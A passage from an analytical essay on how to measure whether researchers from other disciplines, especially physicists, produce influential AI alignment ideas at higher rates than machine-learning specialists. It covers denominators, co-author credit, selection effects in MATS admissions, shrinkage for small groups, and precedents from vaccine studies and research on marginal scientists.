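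This formula ignores bias in the sample, which is a greater danger. WHO suggests repeating the calculation with the population share a few percentage points higher and lower. If outsiders could be anywhere from 15% to 25% of the field, the ratio could range from 3.8 down to 2.0 before allowing for chance. Combining the extreme shares of the field with the extreme limits for their share of the ideas gives a range of 0.7 to 10. This is wider than a 95% interval because it assumes that both errors are large and push in the same direction, but it shows roughly how little 20 ideas and a doubtful survey can establish.

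Mistakes in coding people's backgrounds have a more predictable effect. If coders make the same kinds of mistake about people with influential ideas as about everyone else, insiders and outsiders get mixed together and the ratio moves towards 1. *Exposure misclassification bias in the estimation of vaccine effectiveness* finds that such errors always make a vaccine look less effective than it is. If coders recognise 90% of outsiders but wrongly label 5% of insiders as outsiders, a true ratio of 2.67 would be measured as 2.27. But if coders treat famous authors differently, the error can raise or lower the ratio. Relabelling just two well-known insiders as outsiders, each with one idea on the list, would raise the outsiders' count from 8 to 10 and the ratio from 2.67 to 4.

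### Matching ideas to the field that produced them

Dividing the number of old ideas by the number of researchers today can produce a large difference between groups that performed equally well. In 2012, for example, the field was much smaller than it is now and probably had a different mix of people. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) found that research activity had increased significantly since 2015, and the shift in recorded events from foundations and strategy to other work suggests that the mix of disciplines changed too.

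In this invented example, the field has an early period of 100 person-years and a late one of 900, each with 10 influential ideas. Outsiders did 70% of the work in the early period and 20% in the late one.

| | Early period | Late period | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' person-years | 70 | 180 | 250 |
| Insiders' person-years | 30 | 720 | 750 |
| Outsiders' ideas | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Insiders' ideas | 3 | 8 | 11 |
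| Outsiders' ideas per 100 person-years | 10 | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| Insiders' ideas per 100 person-years | 10 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Rate ratio | 1 | 1 | 2.45 |

Outsiders and insiders had the same rate in each period, but pooling the periods makes outsiders look almost two and a half times as productive. This is because everyone produced more influential ideas per year of work in the early period, when most researchers were outsiders. Using the 20% outsider share from a survey of the field today for all 20 ideas would inflate the ratio further, to 3.27.

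Ideas per person-year could plausibly fall over time in a real field. The easier ideas may be found first, recent ideas have had less time to become influential, and a list limited to the top 20 can't grow with the field. This would bias the comparison only if outsiders' share of the work had changed. If their share had risen, pooling the years would make them look worse than they were.

The simplest remedy is to calculate how many ideas outsiders would have produced if they had performed as well as everyone else. They did 70% of the work behind the first 10 ideas and 20% behind the second 10, so the expected number is 7 + 2 = 9, which is how many they produced.

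With more data, an analyst can use the regression that Paddy Farrington, a statistician, popularised for vaccines in 1993. It matches each case to the share of vaccinated people in the population at the time. For alignment, the equation would be

ln[*c* / (1 − *c*)] = ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] + *a*,

where *p* is the outsiders' share of the work when an idea appeared, *c* is the chance that its author was an outsider, and *a* is the logarithm of the rate ratio. If the groups perform equally well, *a* is zero. The regression also gives a confidence interval, and can include other differences between researchers, such as their experience.

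Ideas also take time to develop. Horváth and colleagues compared each week's infections with the vaccination rate two weeks earlier, assuming immunity took that long to build up. A research idea might take a year or two, so an idea published in 2022 should perhaps be matched to the field as it was in 2021. Horváth and colleagues also reported results only from after week 20 of 2021, because vaccination rates had been changing too fast before then. Excluding every period of rapid change in alignment might leave little data.

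Splitting the data by period leaves fewer ideas in each part. In *Application of the screening method for estimating COVID-19 vaccine effectiveness*, Perumal, Schönfeld and Wichmann (2024) could divide German cases by age and four-week interval because they had 1.6 million symptomatic cases with known vaccination status from six months alone. Twenty ideas may support two periods, or at most three.

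### Co-authors

Most of these examples treat each idea as the work of one person, but many influential papers have several authors. Suppose outsiders are 20% of the field, and a list of 20 ideas includes 4 by outsiders alone, 8 by insiders alone and 8 by mixed teams. The ratio of the outsiders' rate per researcher to the insiders' rate is then 1 if insiders get all the credit for the mixed teams' ideas, and 6 if outsiders do.

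| Rule for mixed teams | Outsiders' ideas | Insiders' ideas | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders get all the credit | 12 | 8 | 6.0 |
| Both groups get full credit | 12 | 16 | 3.0 |
| The lead author's group gets all the credit | 8 | 12 | 2.7 |
| Each author gets a quarter | 6 | 14 | 1.7 |
| Insiders get all the credit | 4 | 16 | 1.0 |

Counting every idea that "involved a physicist" as an outsider's idea gives outsiders all the credit for work they shared with insiders. This rule favours small groups even when nobody has any advantage. If each idea came from four people picked at random from a field where 20% are outsiders, 59% of the teams would include at least one outsider. Crediting all of those ideas to outsiders would make their rate per researcher 5.8 times that of insiders.

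Equal fractions avoid this problem because they divide credit among authors the same way the denominator counts researchers. They are still crude, since the person who had the idea may get no more credit than someone who ran an experiment. Giving all the credit to the lead author is a reasonable check where that person usually had the idea. If the two rules give similar ratios, the choice between them doesn't matter much. If they don't, an analyst should publish both results.

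### One person with several ideas

Influential ideas also come disproportionately from a few people. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* credits Paul Christiano with both eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, and iterated amplification, a proposal for training AI systems with the help of earlier ones. If a coder assigns Christiano to a different discipline, both ideas move to that discipline's count.

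Suppose one outsider wrote 4 of the 8 outsiders' ideas, and everyone else on the list wrote one. Without this person, outsiders wrote 4 of the remaining 16 ideas, and the ratio at a 20% share falls from 2.67 to 1.33. The previous confidence intervals are too narrow because one person wrote half of the outsiders' ideas.

An approximate correction is to square each person's number of ideas, add the squares, and divide by the square of the group's total. For outsiders this gives (16 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/64, or 0.31, which replaces the 1/8 in the standard error. The insiders' term is still 1/12. If the share of researchers is known, the approximate interval widens from 1.09–6.5 to 0.78–9.2.

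Another option is to count the people who had at least one influential idea. There are 5 outsiders and 12 insiders, which gives a ratio of 1.67. But this ignores how many influential ideas each person had, which a recruiter may care about. If a discipline occasionally produces someone with four major ideas, that is a good reason to recruit from it, and the average should include that person. However, one such person is little evidence of how often the discipline will produce another.

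### Who chose the list

The choice of which ideas to count may affect the rates more than any of the arithmetic. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, for example, surveys in detail what its author sees as progress, concentrating on the last four or five years. That focus suits an essay on how far the field has come in aligning language models, but if the survey were used to compare disciplines, it would probably favour people who work on language models over those who did earlier theoretical work.

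Wentworth's list of influential ideas would be very different. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he writes that Bob, the invented newcomer who works on debate, has made no progress on any likely bottleneck, so Wentworth would leave out Bob's results. A later reviewer complained that most of the post read like someone who likes physics-style approaches objecting to other researchers' taste. If the reviewer is right, Wentworth's list would contain many ideas from physicists partly because he thinks like one. A list by someone at a large AI company could be biased against physicists' ideas for the same reason.

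The choice of what to count can greatly change a rate ratio, as a vaccine study shows. In *An Assessment of the Screening Method to Evaluate Vaccine Effectiveness*, Cohen, Taylor and colleagues (2012) studied a vaccine against seven types of pneumococcus, a bacterium that can cause severe infections in young children. For 2004, counting only infections with those seven types gave an effectiveness of 62%, or a rate ratio of 0.38. Counting infections with any type gave −104%, or a ratio of 2.04, as if the vaccine had doubled the risk. Both calculations used the same population vaccination rate of 92%.

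Nobody expects that vaccine to prevent infections with other types, so the narrower count is the better test. Wentworth could similarly argue that physicists should be judged only on the hard problems. This would be reasonable if people agreed in advance on which problems were hard, but the result would be worthless if he picked them after seeing where physicists had succeeded.

Choosing ideas by citation count can also introduce bias, because people mostly cite work they know. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve machine-learning and language-processing conferences and found that research on AI safety and on AI ethics formed two largely separate networks, with 83.1% of links falling within one network or the other. If alignment theorists and experimenters are similarly separate, the larger group will collect more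 citations because it has more people to cite its work. Influential ideas may also be wrong. In a pilot study for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a coder looked for independent verification in ten alignment papers and found none.

The best protection is to have several people who disagree about alignment each list the influential ideas before anyone looks up the authors' backgrounds. An analyst can then calculate a ratio for each list. If outsiders do better on the lists of both Wentworth and his critics, the result is much more convincing than a result from a compromise list. If they do better only on Wentworth's, the disagreement is about which ideas matter, and more careful counting won't resolve it.

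### Small disciplines

A single idea can greatly change the rate for a small discipline. Suppose again that philosophers are 2% of the field. If they produced none of the 20 ideas, their rate ratio compared with everyone else is 0. With one idea it is 2.6, and with two it is 5.4. With one idea, the exact 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.06 to 16, so philosophers could produce influential ideas at a far lower or far higher rate than other researchers.

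Finding no influential ideas from a discipline is weak evidence that its rate per researcher is low. For a discipline with none of 20 ideas, the upper limit of the exact interval for its share is 17%. If that discipline makes up 2% of the field, its members could still produce influential ideas at almost ten times the rate of everyone else. Similarly, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* found no independent verification in a pilot study of ten papers, and could conclude only that it probably occurs in fewer than 27.8% of alignment papers.

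Vaccine researchers have the same trouble with small groups. When Perumal and colleagues tried to estimate how well vaccines prevented deaths and intensive-care admissions among children, many four-week intervals had one case or none, so the estimates "fluctuated wildly" depending on whether that one child was vaccinated.

In Cohen and colleagues' data for 2009, 97% of children in the population were vaccinated, as were 99 of the 100 sick children with known vaccination histories. The formula gave an even stranger result here, an effectiveness of −240%, as if vaccinated children were 3.4 times as likely to fall ill as unvaccinated children. That figure depended on a single unvaccinated child, and if three of the 100 had been unvaccinated, the ratio would have been about 1.1.

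One remedy is shrinkage, which moves each discipline's rate towards the average for the whole field, and moves it further when there is less evidence. An easy way to do this is to add the same amount of imaginary work, at the average rate, to every discipline. The invented field in the table has 20 ideas from 1,000 person-years, an average of 2 ideas per 100 person-years. The last column shows each discipline's rate after adding 100 person-years and 2 ideas to its row.

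| Discipline | Person-years | Ideas | Raw rate per 100 | Shrunken rate per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 700 | 12 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Physics | 100 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Neuroscience | 30 | 0 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Philosophy | 20 | 1 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Everything else | 150 | 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Philosophy has the highest raw rate, but its shrunken rate is below that of physics because physicists had four ideas and philosophers only one. The rate for neuroscience rises from zero to 1.5, which is sensible because the group would have produced only 0.6 ideas on average at the overall rate. The rate for machine learning hardly changes because its 700 actual person-years outweigh the 100 hypothetical ones used for shrinkage.

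The amount of imaginary work to add depends on how much the analyst thinks disciplines really differ. Adding 100 person-years assumes that their true rates vary quite a lot, with a standard deviation of about 70% of the average. Someone who expects disciplines to be more alike should add more. With 500 person-years and 10 ideas, physics falls to 2.3 and philosophy to 2.1. With many disciplines, an analyst could estimate the right amount from the data, but five rows and 20 ideas are too few, so it is better to show the results for several amounts.

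Without shrinkage, the top of any ranking will usually be a tiny discipline, and the bottom will be full of them, because chance moves the rates of small groups the most. But shrinkage also makes a small, exceptional discipline look ordinary until more evidence arrives. An advocate for philosophy could object that it assumes philosophers are probably like everyone else, which is the point in dispute. Shrinkage is therefore a good guide to which discipline is most likely to do well next, but a poor reason to stop funding a small experiment with philosophers.

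### What raw counts can show

A raw count can show that people from a discipline can contribute. Adam Shai's work on language models shows that a neuroscientist can do useful alignment research, no matter how many other neuroscientists tried. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth says that, in his experience, some people can make headway on the hard problems, and a few examples would be enough to support that. He adds that these people are most notably physicists. To support that comparison between disciplines, he needs to know how many physicists and non-physicists tried.

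A raw count can show which group produced more influential ideas per researcher even if we only know a limit on the outsiders' share of the field. If outsiders produced 8 of 20 influential ideas and every plausible estimate puts them below 30% of the field, their rate per researcher is more than 1.55 times everyone else's, before allowing for chance.

Raw counts also show where a field's output came from, which may interest a historian or a funder reviewing past grants. Suppose outsiders were 60 of the field's 100 researchers and produced 8 of its 20 ideas. Their rate ratio is only 0.44, but they still produced 40% of the ideas, and without them the field would have needed another source for those ideas. If insiders had filled those 60 places and matched the rate of the existing insiders, they would have produced 18 ideas instead of 8. But the existing insiders may have done well for reasons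 largely unrelated to machine learning, in which case new recruits from the same discipline might not match them.

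## Checking whether a difference in rates reflects discipline or selection

Suppose perfect data showed that physicists in alignment research produced twice as many influential ideas per person as machine-learning specialists. A funder still couldn't conclude that studying physics makes people better at alignment, because the physicists in the field are not typical physicists. They chose to leave physics, a programme or employer picked them from among many applicants, and they stayed long enough to be counted. If any of these steps worked differently for machine-learning specialists, this selection effect could account for the whole difference.

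Selection alone can produce a large difference in rates. In an invented example, physicists and machine-learning specialists apply to a programme, and research ability follows the same bell curve in both groups. The programme admits specialists who are more than 1 standard deviation above the average, but physicists only if they are more than 1.5 above it. Everyone more than 2.5 standard deviations above the average eventually has one influential idea, and nobody else does. About 3.9% of the admitted specialists and 9.3% of the admitted physicists will then have an influential idea, so the physicists' rate is 2.4 times the specialists' even though training made no difference. If the programme had instead lowered the bar for physicists to 0.5 to get a more varied cohort, their rate would have been about half the specialists'.

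Applicants also select themselves. A machine-learning specialist can sometimes move into alignment by changing teams, while a physicist may have to give up a career in physics. If only the most determined physicists switch, their determination may explain their success.

### How MATS scored applicants in 2026

MATS's scoring for its summer 2026 cohort shows how a programme can hold some outsiders to a higher standard without any rule about disciplines. Applicants applied to streams, each run by a mentor or a small group of mentors with a particular research area. A language model graded applicants for empirical research on several components. According to MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, the combined score, from 0 to 4, was 50% research skills, 35% technical execution and 15% soft skills. MATS multiplied only the research-skills part by 1.0 if the applicant's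 experience was directly relevant to the streams they had applied to, 0.85 if it was adjacent and 0.60 if it was distant.

A distant applicant therefore needed a raw research score about 1.67 times as high as a direct applicant's to get equal credit. If each component also ran from 0 to 4, a distant applicant could get at most 2.4 for research skills, less than a direct applicant who scored 3. Someone who scored 3 on every component would get 3.0 overall with direct experience and 2.4 with distant experience. Full marks for technical execution and soft skills would raise the distant applicant's overall score only to 2.9.

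Applicants from distant fields who got in may therefore have been stronger researchers than the average fellow. But if experience in a distant field is less useful, their higher raw scores may only have made up for that. MATS also let some people through to the mentors on grounds other than the score.

An applicant's discipline does not determine how relevant their experience is to a stream. A physicist who has spent two years studying the inner workings of neural networks has direct experience for an interpretability stream, while a machine-learning engineer who has only built film recommendation systems may have distant experience for it. MATS tells applicants that machine-learning experience is helpful but not required, and that many successful fellows come from mathematics, physics, policy research and other analytical fields. Outsiders probably got the 0.60 multiplier more often than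 insiders, but MATS has not published the rates by discipline.

The weights for technical skills were more closely tied to discipline. Machine-learning engineering made up 17.5% of the total and mathematics 7%, so a physicist with excellent mathematics but no engineering experience was at a disadvantage even with direct experience.

MATS's *A3 — Are the composite weights right?* compares the composite weights with those that would best have predicted which applicants mentors ranked. The sample was 480 applicants who had reached the mentors, and at least one stream ranked 65 of them.

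| Component | Weight in 2026 | Weight that best predicted mentors' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Research skills, after the multiplier | 50% | 57% |
| Machine-learning engineering | 17.5% | 0% |
| Software engineering | 10.5% | 15% |
| Mathematics | 7% | 23% |
| Soft skills | 15% | 5% |

The usual measure of such predictions is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen ranked applicant has a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one. A coin toss gives 0.5. The 2026 weights and equal weights on all five components both gave 0.67, and the best-fitting weights gave 0.71. These differences are well within the margin of error.

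MATS also tried other multipliers and concluded that the existing ones were essentially optimal, because none raised the AUC by as much as 0.01. But for distant experience it tried only values from 0.4 to 0.7, so it never tested the score without that discount. The sample also mostly excludes people the discount kept from reaching the mentors. Most importantly, MATS was predicting mentors' choices, not the quality of later research. If mentors underrate people from distant fields, a score that underrates them in the same way will predict those choices very well.

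### How well applications predicted later results

MATS has also compared applications with mentors' ratings of fellows during the programme. Each rating averages four scores, for domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. The application features included a coding-test score, education level and, for cohorts 8.0 and 9.0, reviewers' scores. Together they explained 8% of the variation in ratings (R²) among 57 fellows in cohort 7.0, 34% among 67 in 8.0 and 26% among 55 in 9.0. MATS summarises this as less than 25%, although two of the three figures are higher.

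Even these figures are probably too high, because MATS appears to have used nine features for the two later cohorts, and nine columns of random numbers would on average explain about 17% of the variation among 55 people. Most of the variation in mentors' ratings of fellows therefore came from things the applications didn't capture, such as the project, the mentor or luck. This makes it hard to remove selection effects statistically. An analyst could compare physicists and machine-learning specialists with similar application scores, but two people with the same score might still differ greatly in ability.

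The coding test is a clearer example of a criterion that affected admission but did not predict performance. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that test scores predicted who got in, with AUCs from 0.70 to 0.78 in three cohorts. The scores' correlations with mentors' ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02. MATS takes this as a reason to give the test less weight.

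Selection could explain part of the result, however. An applicant with a poor coding score needed some other strength to get in, such as an impressive research record. Among the people admitted, weak coders may therefore be better researchers than strong coders, which would hide a real benefit from coding skill. The same can happen with discipline. If physicists need to be exceptional in some other way to get in, those admitted may outperform other fellows because of that other strength rather than their training in physics.

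An advocate for outsiders might quote MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*, which covers 86 fellows from cohort 9.0. The 40 with an academic referee from AI or machine learning had an average rating of 7.18 out of 10, compared with 7.67 for the rest. The nine with an academic referee from another science or technical field averaged 7.90, compared with 7.38 for everyone else.

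A referee's field is only a rough guide to a fellow's discipline, but this seems to be the closest any programme has come to publishing a comparison of disciplines. The second difference rests on nine people and has a margin of error of about 0.8 points. The first difference has a margin of about 0.5 points, so it is barely statistically significant, and it is one of seven comparisons. Selection would also produce the first difference if applicants without a machine-learning referee had to be stronger in other ways. This cohort predates the 2026 multipliers, but reviewers may have informally applied a similar discount.

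Publications are a more distant outcome, but in some ways a better one, because they don't depend on a mentor's impression. MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* matched applications to a record of alumni's papers and fitted a separate model to each of four cohorts to predict who would publish at least once after the programme. The models did not include discipline as a feature, and their AUCs were 0.72 to 0.78. Reviewers' scores for an applicant's existing publication record contributed most in the two cohorts that had them, so the clearest result is that people who have published tend to publish again.

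These AUCs are also too high, because MATS fitted and tested each model on the same people. One cohort had only 21 people, 10 of whom had published, and a model with several features can fit so few people well by chance. The 95% interval is 0.56 to 0.97 for that cohort and 0.54 to 0.94 for a cohort of 26 people.

Time since the programme affects publication much more than any of these features seem to. In cohort 6.1, 31 of 33 fellows had published something, compared with 12 of 87 in cohort 9.0, who had only had about six months to publish. If a programme had recently begun admitting more neuroscientists, they would appear to publish less than everyone else just because they had had less time on average.

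The measures of success are also only weakly correlated with each other, if at all. Fellows write a research plan during the programme, and reviewers grade it. MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports correlations between these grades and mentors' ratings of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three cohorts. The grades' correlation with later publication was close to zero in all three. Physicists could therefore do well on one measure and badly on another. None of the measures comes close to counting influential ideas, which are too rare for a count from a cohort of this size to be informative.

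### Other differences between outsiders and insiders

People from different disciplines tend to work on different problems, and some subfields may yield influential ideas more easily than others. In MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, mathematical skill was the strongest predictor of being ranked by an interpretability stream, but it made little difference for streams that test models for dangerous capabilities. Physicists are therefore likely to be more common in interpretability.

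Suppose interpretability researchers have 6 influential ideas per 100 people and everyone else has 2, regardless of discipline. If 80% of physicists and 30% of insiders work on interpretability, physicists have 5.2 ideas per 100 people and insiders have 3.2, a ratio of 1.6. Comparing physicists only with insiders in the same subfield gives a ratio of 1.

That comparison may remove too much, though. If Wentworth is right that physicists see a way into hard problems that others avoid, their choice of subfield is one of the benefits of their training, and adjusting for subfield leaves that benefit out. It is best to report the ratio with and without the adjustment.

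Mentorship could also explain a difference in rates. In the 2024 alumni survey, 72% of respondents called mentorship the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and MATS found that mentors with little time or experience provided less value. If a few excellent mentors prefer to work with physicists, physicists will do better because of their mentors rather than their training. An analyst could compare fellows with the same mentor, but most mentors have too few fellows for the comparison to be informative.

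Researchers from other fields may also be more senior. The typical PIBBSS fellow in 2023 was finishing a doctorate or had just finished one, while only 20% of the alumni in the MATS survey had a doctorate. Comparing these two groups would mix the effect of coming from another field with that of several more years of research. A fair comparison would match physicists who have doctorates with machine-learning specialists who also have them.

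People who leave the field are often missing from the data, as in MATS's 2025 alumni survey. Only about 28% of alumni answered it (123 of the 446 fellows MATS counted over its first four years). MATS warns that those who volunteered were more engaged and successful than the rest.

The results support that warning. All ten respondents from cohorts 5.0 and 5.1 reported a publication, but MATS's record of alumni papers lists one for only 33 of the 51 people in those cohorts. If ten of the 51 were picked at random, the chance that all ten had a listed paper would be less than 1%. However, respondents may have counted blog posts that the record omits.

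The employment figures are harder to trust. MATS's table implies that about 95% of the 106 respondents it analysed worked at AI safety organisations, but the text below it gives 50 to 80% or more. The table also implies that 81% worked at leading AI companies, so either the two categories overlap heavily or the responses were miscoded. MATS also counted missing answers as "no", which could only have lowered these percentages.

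*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers more than 600 profiles of participants and alumni from nine fellowships, and reports a preliminary finding that around 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety. Adding each person's discipline to such a dataset could show whether physicists leave more often than others.

### Four possible denominators

An analyst comparing physicists with machine-learning specialists has to decide which physicists to count. The table uses invented numbers, in which physicists produced 2 influential ideas and specialists produced 8.

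| People counted | Physicists | Machine-learning specialists | Rate ratio | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates of the discipline | 100,000 | 50,000 | 0.13 | How likely is someone who studies this subject to have an influential idea in alignment? |
| Applicants | 400 | 1,000 | 0.63 | How many ideas result from each application? |
| Entrants | 20 | 100 | 1.25 | How many ideas result from each place awarded? |
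| Working researchers | 10 | 80 | 2.0 | How productive are the people now in the field? |

The same ten ideas can make physicists look eight times less productive or twice as productive, depending on the denominator. The ratio per graduate is low mainly because few physicists ever apply. It is somewhat useful for planning a campaign aimed at whole university departments, but it is almost no evidence of how good physicists are at alignment.

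The ratio per applicant includes rejected people, so a higher bar for physicists can't raise it. In the bell-curve example, where the ratio per entrant was 2.4, the ratio per applicant is exactly 1, however many applicants each group sent. But a high bar can lower the ratio per applicant if it keeps out physicists who would have done well.

The ratio per entrant is the most useful for a fellowship or a funder, because each place costs money whether or not the person succeeds. The ratio per working researcher leaves out the half of the physicists and the fifth of the specialists who left, which may be reasonable for an employer hiring experienced researchers but not for a training programme. MATS could calculate the ratios per applicant and per entrant if it recorded each person's discipline.

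### How the next physicist would do

Even the ratio per entrant describes people the programme has already admitted. A committee filling one more place needs to know how the next physicist would do compared with the next machine-learning specialist, and averages for past fellows can be a misleading guide to this.

Suppose a programme has admitted 20 physicists, who produced 4 influential ideas, and 100 specialists, who produced 15. The physicists averaged 0.20 ideas each and the specialists 0.15. But five outstanding physicists, whom any committee would have taken, produced 3 of the physicists' 4 ideas. The other 15 produced only one, or 0.07 each. If the 20 specialists who barely got in produced 2 ideas, or 0.10 each, an extra place should probably go to a specialist.

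Economists who study discrimination in lending face the same difficulty. If borrowers from one group repay more often, the bank may be holding that group to a higher standard, or the group may include more people who were never a risk. Economists therefore have to infer the bank's standard from the borrowers who only just got a loan.

Selection can also be a reason to recruit outsiders, even if their training doesn't help. In the bell-curve example, the best rejected physicist is almost 1.5 standard deviations above average, while the best rejected specialist is only 1 above. The programme's bar for physicists is too high, so it should give its next place to the physicist. If MATS's discount for distant experience is too harsh, it may be turning away good people in the same way.

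MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* comes closest to testing applicants near the cutoff. In 2026, MATS advanced 14 applicants to the mentors for their excellent coding scores, even though their overall scores were too low. Streams ranked five of them, but none of the 14 lowest-scoring applicants who had advanced normally. MATS concluded that the exception had added clear value.

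But those 14 don't seem to have barely qualified. Their average score for empirical research was 0.06, compared with 1.78 for the applicants MATS rejected and 2.55 for another 14 it admitted for their coding. They may have qualified through a different research track, in which case their empirical research scores would mean little. The comparison therefore doesn't show how the applicants admitted for their coding compare with people who barely qualified.

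An applicant's chances also did not rise steadily with the score. MATS's *B6 — How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* divides the applicants who reached the mentors into tenths by score. Streams ranked 19% of the lowest tenth, 7% of the second, 30% of the third, 2% of the fourth and 28% of the fifth. MATS sees a floor below which almost nobody succeeds, and suggests automatically rejecting the lowest 30 or 40%. That policy would have excluded people mentors wanted, since streams ranked 30% of the third tenth.

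MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* also offers a little evidence on whether quality falls as a programme expands. It reports average mentor ratings of 7.20, 7.34, 7.16 and 7.52 for cohorts 6.0 to 9.0, which is reassuring. However, the number of rated fellows hardly changed between the first and last of these cohorts, and mentors may judge fellows against others in the same cohort.

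### Comparing people on either side of a cut-off

When admission depends on a cut-off, people just above and just below it should be very similar. If those just above do better later, admission is the likely reason. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

*Will Studying Economics Make You Rich?* (Bleemer and Mehta, 2022) measured the effect of studying a particular subject by using a rule that kept students below a grade threshold from majoring in economics. Students who barely met the threshold earned $22,000 a year (46%) more early in their careers than they would have with their second-choice subject. About half of the gain came from working in better-paid industries, which resembles the effect of subfield in alignment. The gain was very similar to the ordinary difference in earnings between economics graduates and others, so a simple comparison is sometimes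 close to the true effect.

For alignment, the most practical cut-off is the end of a mentor's ranked list. In 2026, MATS put 63 ranked applicants on its waiting list. It could compare them with the lowest-ranked applicants who received offers, and check two years later who was doing alignment research and what they had published. The 2026 score would be a worse cut-off, because 16% of the lowest-scoring fifth of applicants reached the mentors and only 58% of the second-highest fifth did.

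Detecting a rise in the publication rate from 40% to 60% would take about 94 people in each group, which two cohorts could supply. But if a tenth of the people on the waiting list are physicists, a result for physicists alone would take about fifteen cohorts, so programmes would have to pool their records. Some rejected applicants will join another fellowship, which makes admission look less valuable than it is.

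Such a study would show how much difference a place at MATS makes to a physicist who barely gets in, and whether it makes more difference to physicists than to machine-learning specialists. This is close to what a recruiter needs to know. But it would not isolate the effect of having studied physics, because the physicists and specialists near the cut-off may differ in many other ways.

Isolating that would require a threshold for entering physics itself, like the one for economics. The study would also have to follow an enormous number of students, because so few graduates of any subject go into alignment. A small experiment on training would be more feasible. Wentworth argues that physicists know more applied mathematics, so a programme could offer a course in it to a randomly chosen half of its machine-learning fellows and have reviewers grade everyone's research without knowing who took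 the course. A few weeks of teaching can't replace a physics doctorate, so finding no benefit would be only weak evidence against Wentworth's claim, but a clear benefit would be evidence that the training itself helps.

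## Comparing with sciences where outsiders' success rates have been measured

No programme seems to have run that experiment on alignment researchers, but sociologists and economists have followed outsiders in other sciences. Their most useful studies count people who failed as well as people who succeeded.

### A dispute about X-ray astronomy

The closest precedent for the argument about alignment is an exchange in the journal *Social Studies of Science*. In "Marginality and Innovation in Science" (1983), Gieryn and Hirsh asked whether innovations in X-ray astronomy came from marginal scientists, those outside a field or on its edge. One reason to expect this is that newcomers have what the article calls "a useful ignorance of prevailing assumptions and theories". Simonton replied in 1984 with the two-page "Is the marginality effect all that marginal?" (listed in his *Abstracts 1-199*),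 and Handberg replied the same year in *Response To Gieryn And Hirsh*. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, describe the exchange as a debate about how to measure marginality and how much it matters.

The choice of measure matters because a scientist can be marginal in several ways, such as coming from another field, being unusually young, working at an obscure institution or lacking a prestigious degree. In a hypothetical field of 100 scientists, 20 are newcomers from another field, 20 others are very young, 20 others work at obscure institutions, and the remaining 40 are established in every respect. Each of the four groups produces 3 innovations. Two people using the same records could then disagree about whether outsiders produced 3 of the 12 innovations or 9, depending on whether they count only the newcomers from another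 field or all three marginal groups.

Comparing the newcomers with everyone else gives 3 innovations from 20 people against 9 from 80, a rate ratio of 1.33. Comparing the young scientists or the obscure ones with everyone else gives the same ratio. But comparing all the marginal scientists with the established ones gives 9 innovations from 60 people against 3 from 40, a rate ratio of 2. The separate comparisons understate the difference because each counts the other two marginal groups as insiders.

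Comparing physicists with all other alignment researchers wrongly counts neuroscientists and philosophers as insiders. Grouping all outsiders together could hide a strong result for physicists by averaging it with the other outsiders' results.

Jeppesen and Lakhani also cite older research on medicine, molecular biology and protein crystallography, which found that the scientists behind major innovations tended to be marginal. Without the share of marginal scientists in each field, we can't tell from this whether they innovated at a higher rate than other scientists.

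### Prizes for solving companies' problems

Many accounts of successful outsiders include Harrison, the clockmaker who found a practical way to determine longitude at sea. Works in Progress' *The genius of the amateur* lists him with a draper who first observed bacteria and a musician who discovered Uranus. Harrison was competing for a prize of up to £20,000 that the British Parliament had offered in 1714, and Isaac Newton had asserted that only an astronomical method could work. Jeppesen and Lakhani point out that the prize also attracted a huge number of other proposals from people of many backgrounds. Calculating a success rate requires counting those entrants, but lists of successful outsiders omit them.

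Jeppesen and Lakhani studied a modern version of this contest, and they knew how many people had entered as well as how many had won. InnoCentive, a company that grew out of the drug maker Eli Lilly, publishes scientific problems for firms and pays a prize for a solution. The study covers 166 problems from 26 firms, whose own scientists had already failed to solve most of them. InnoCentive sent the problems to as many as 80,000 registered scientists. Of these, 14,659 opened at least one full problem statement, 993 submitted a solution and 59 won a prize. The firms judged the entries without knowing who had written them.

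An outsider here is someone working far from their own expertise. Jeppesen and Lakhani asked everyone who had submitted a solution to rate the problem from 1 (inside my field) to 7 (outside it), and 320 people gave complete answers. They estimated that each step away from a solver's field went with a 3.3% increase in the chance of winning. One winner, a protein crystallographer, used methods common in her field to explain a toxicology result that neither a firm's laboratory nor the specialists it consulted could explain.

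The effect is weaker than its fame suggests. Its p-value is about 0.05 in the full model, and it rose to 0.11 when Jeppesen and Lakhani removed people who had worked in teams. The correlation between distance and winning is 0.09, so distance accounts for less than 1% of the variation in who won. Entrants rated the problem's distance from their own field at 2.9 on average, where 4 marked the field's boundary, so the average entrant was still working within their field, though nearer its edge than its centre. Jeppesen and Lakhani suspect that the benefit reverses at great distances, where people see that they have nothing to offer and don't enter.

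Only entrants rated their distance, so nobody can calculate a success rate by distance for everyone who opened a problem. But Jeppesen and Lakhani also treated women as outsiders, on the grounds that scientific institutions have often excluded them, and there are counts of women at every stage. Some people who opened a problem gave only initials, so the first row includes only those whose sex Jeppesen and Lakhani could infer from a name.

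| People counted | Women who won | Men who won | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened a problem | 9 of about 2,000 (0.45%) | 50 of about 10,800 (0.46%) | 0.97 |
| Submitted a solution | 9 of 113 (8.0%) | 50 of 880 (5.7%) | 1.40 |
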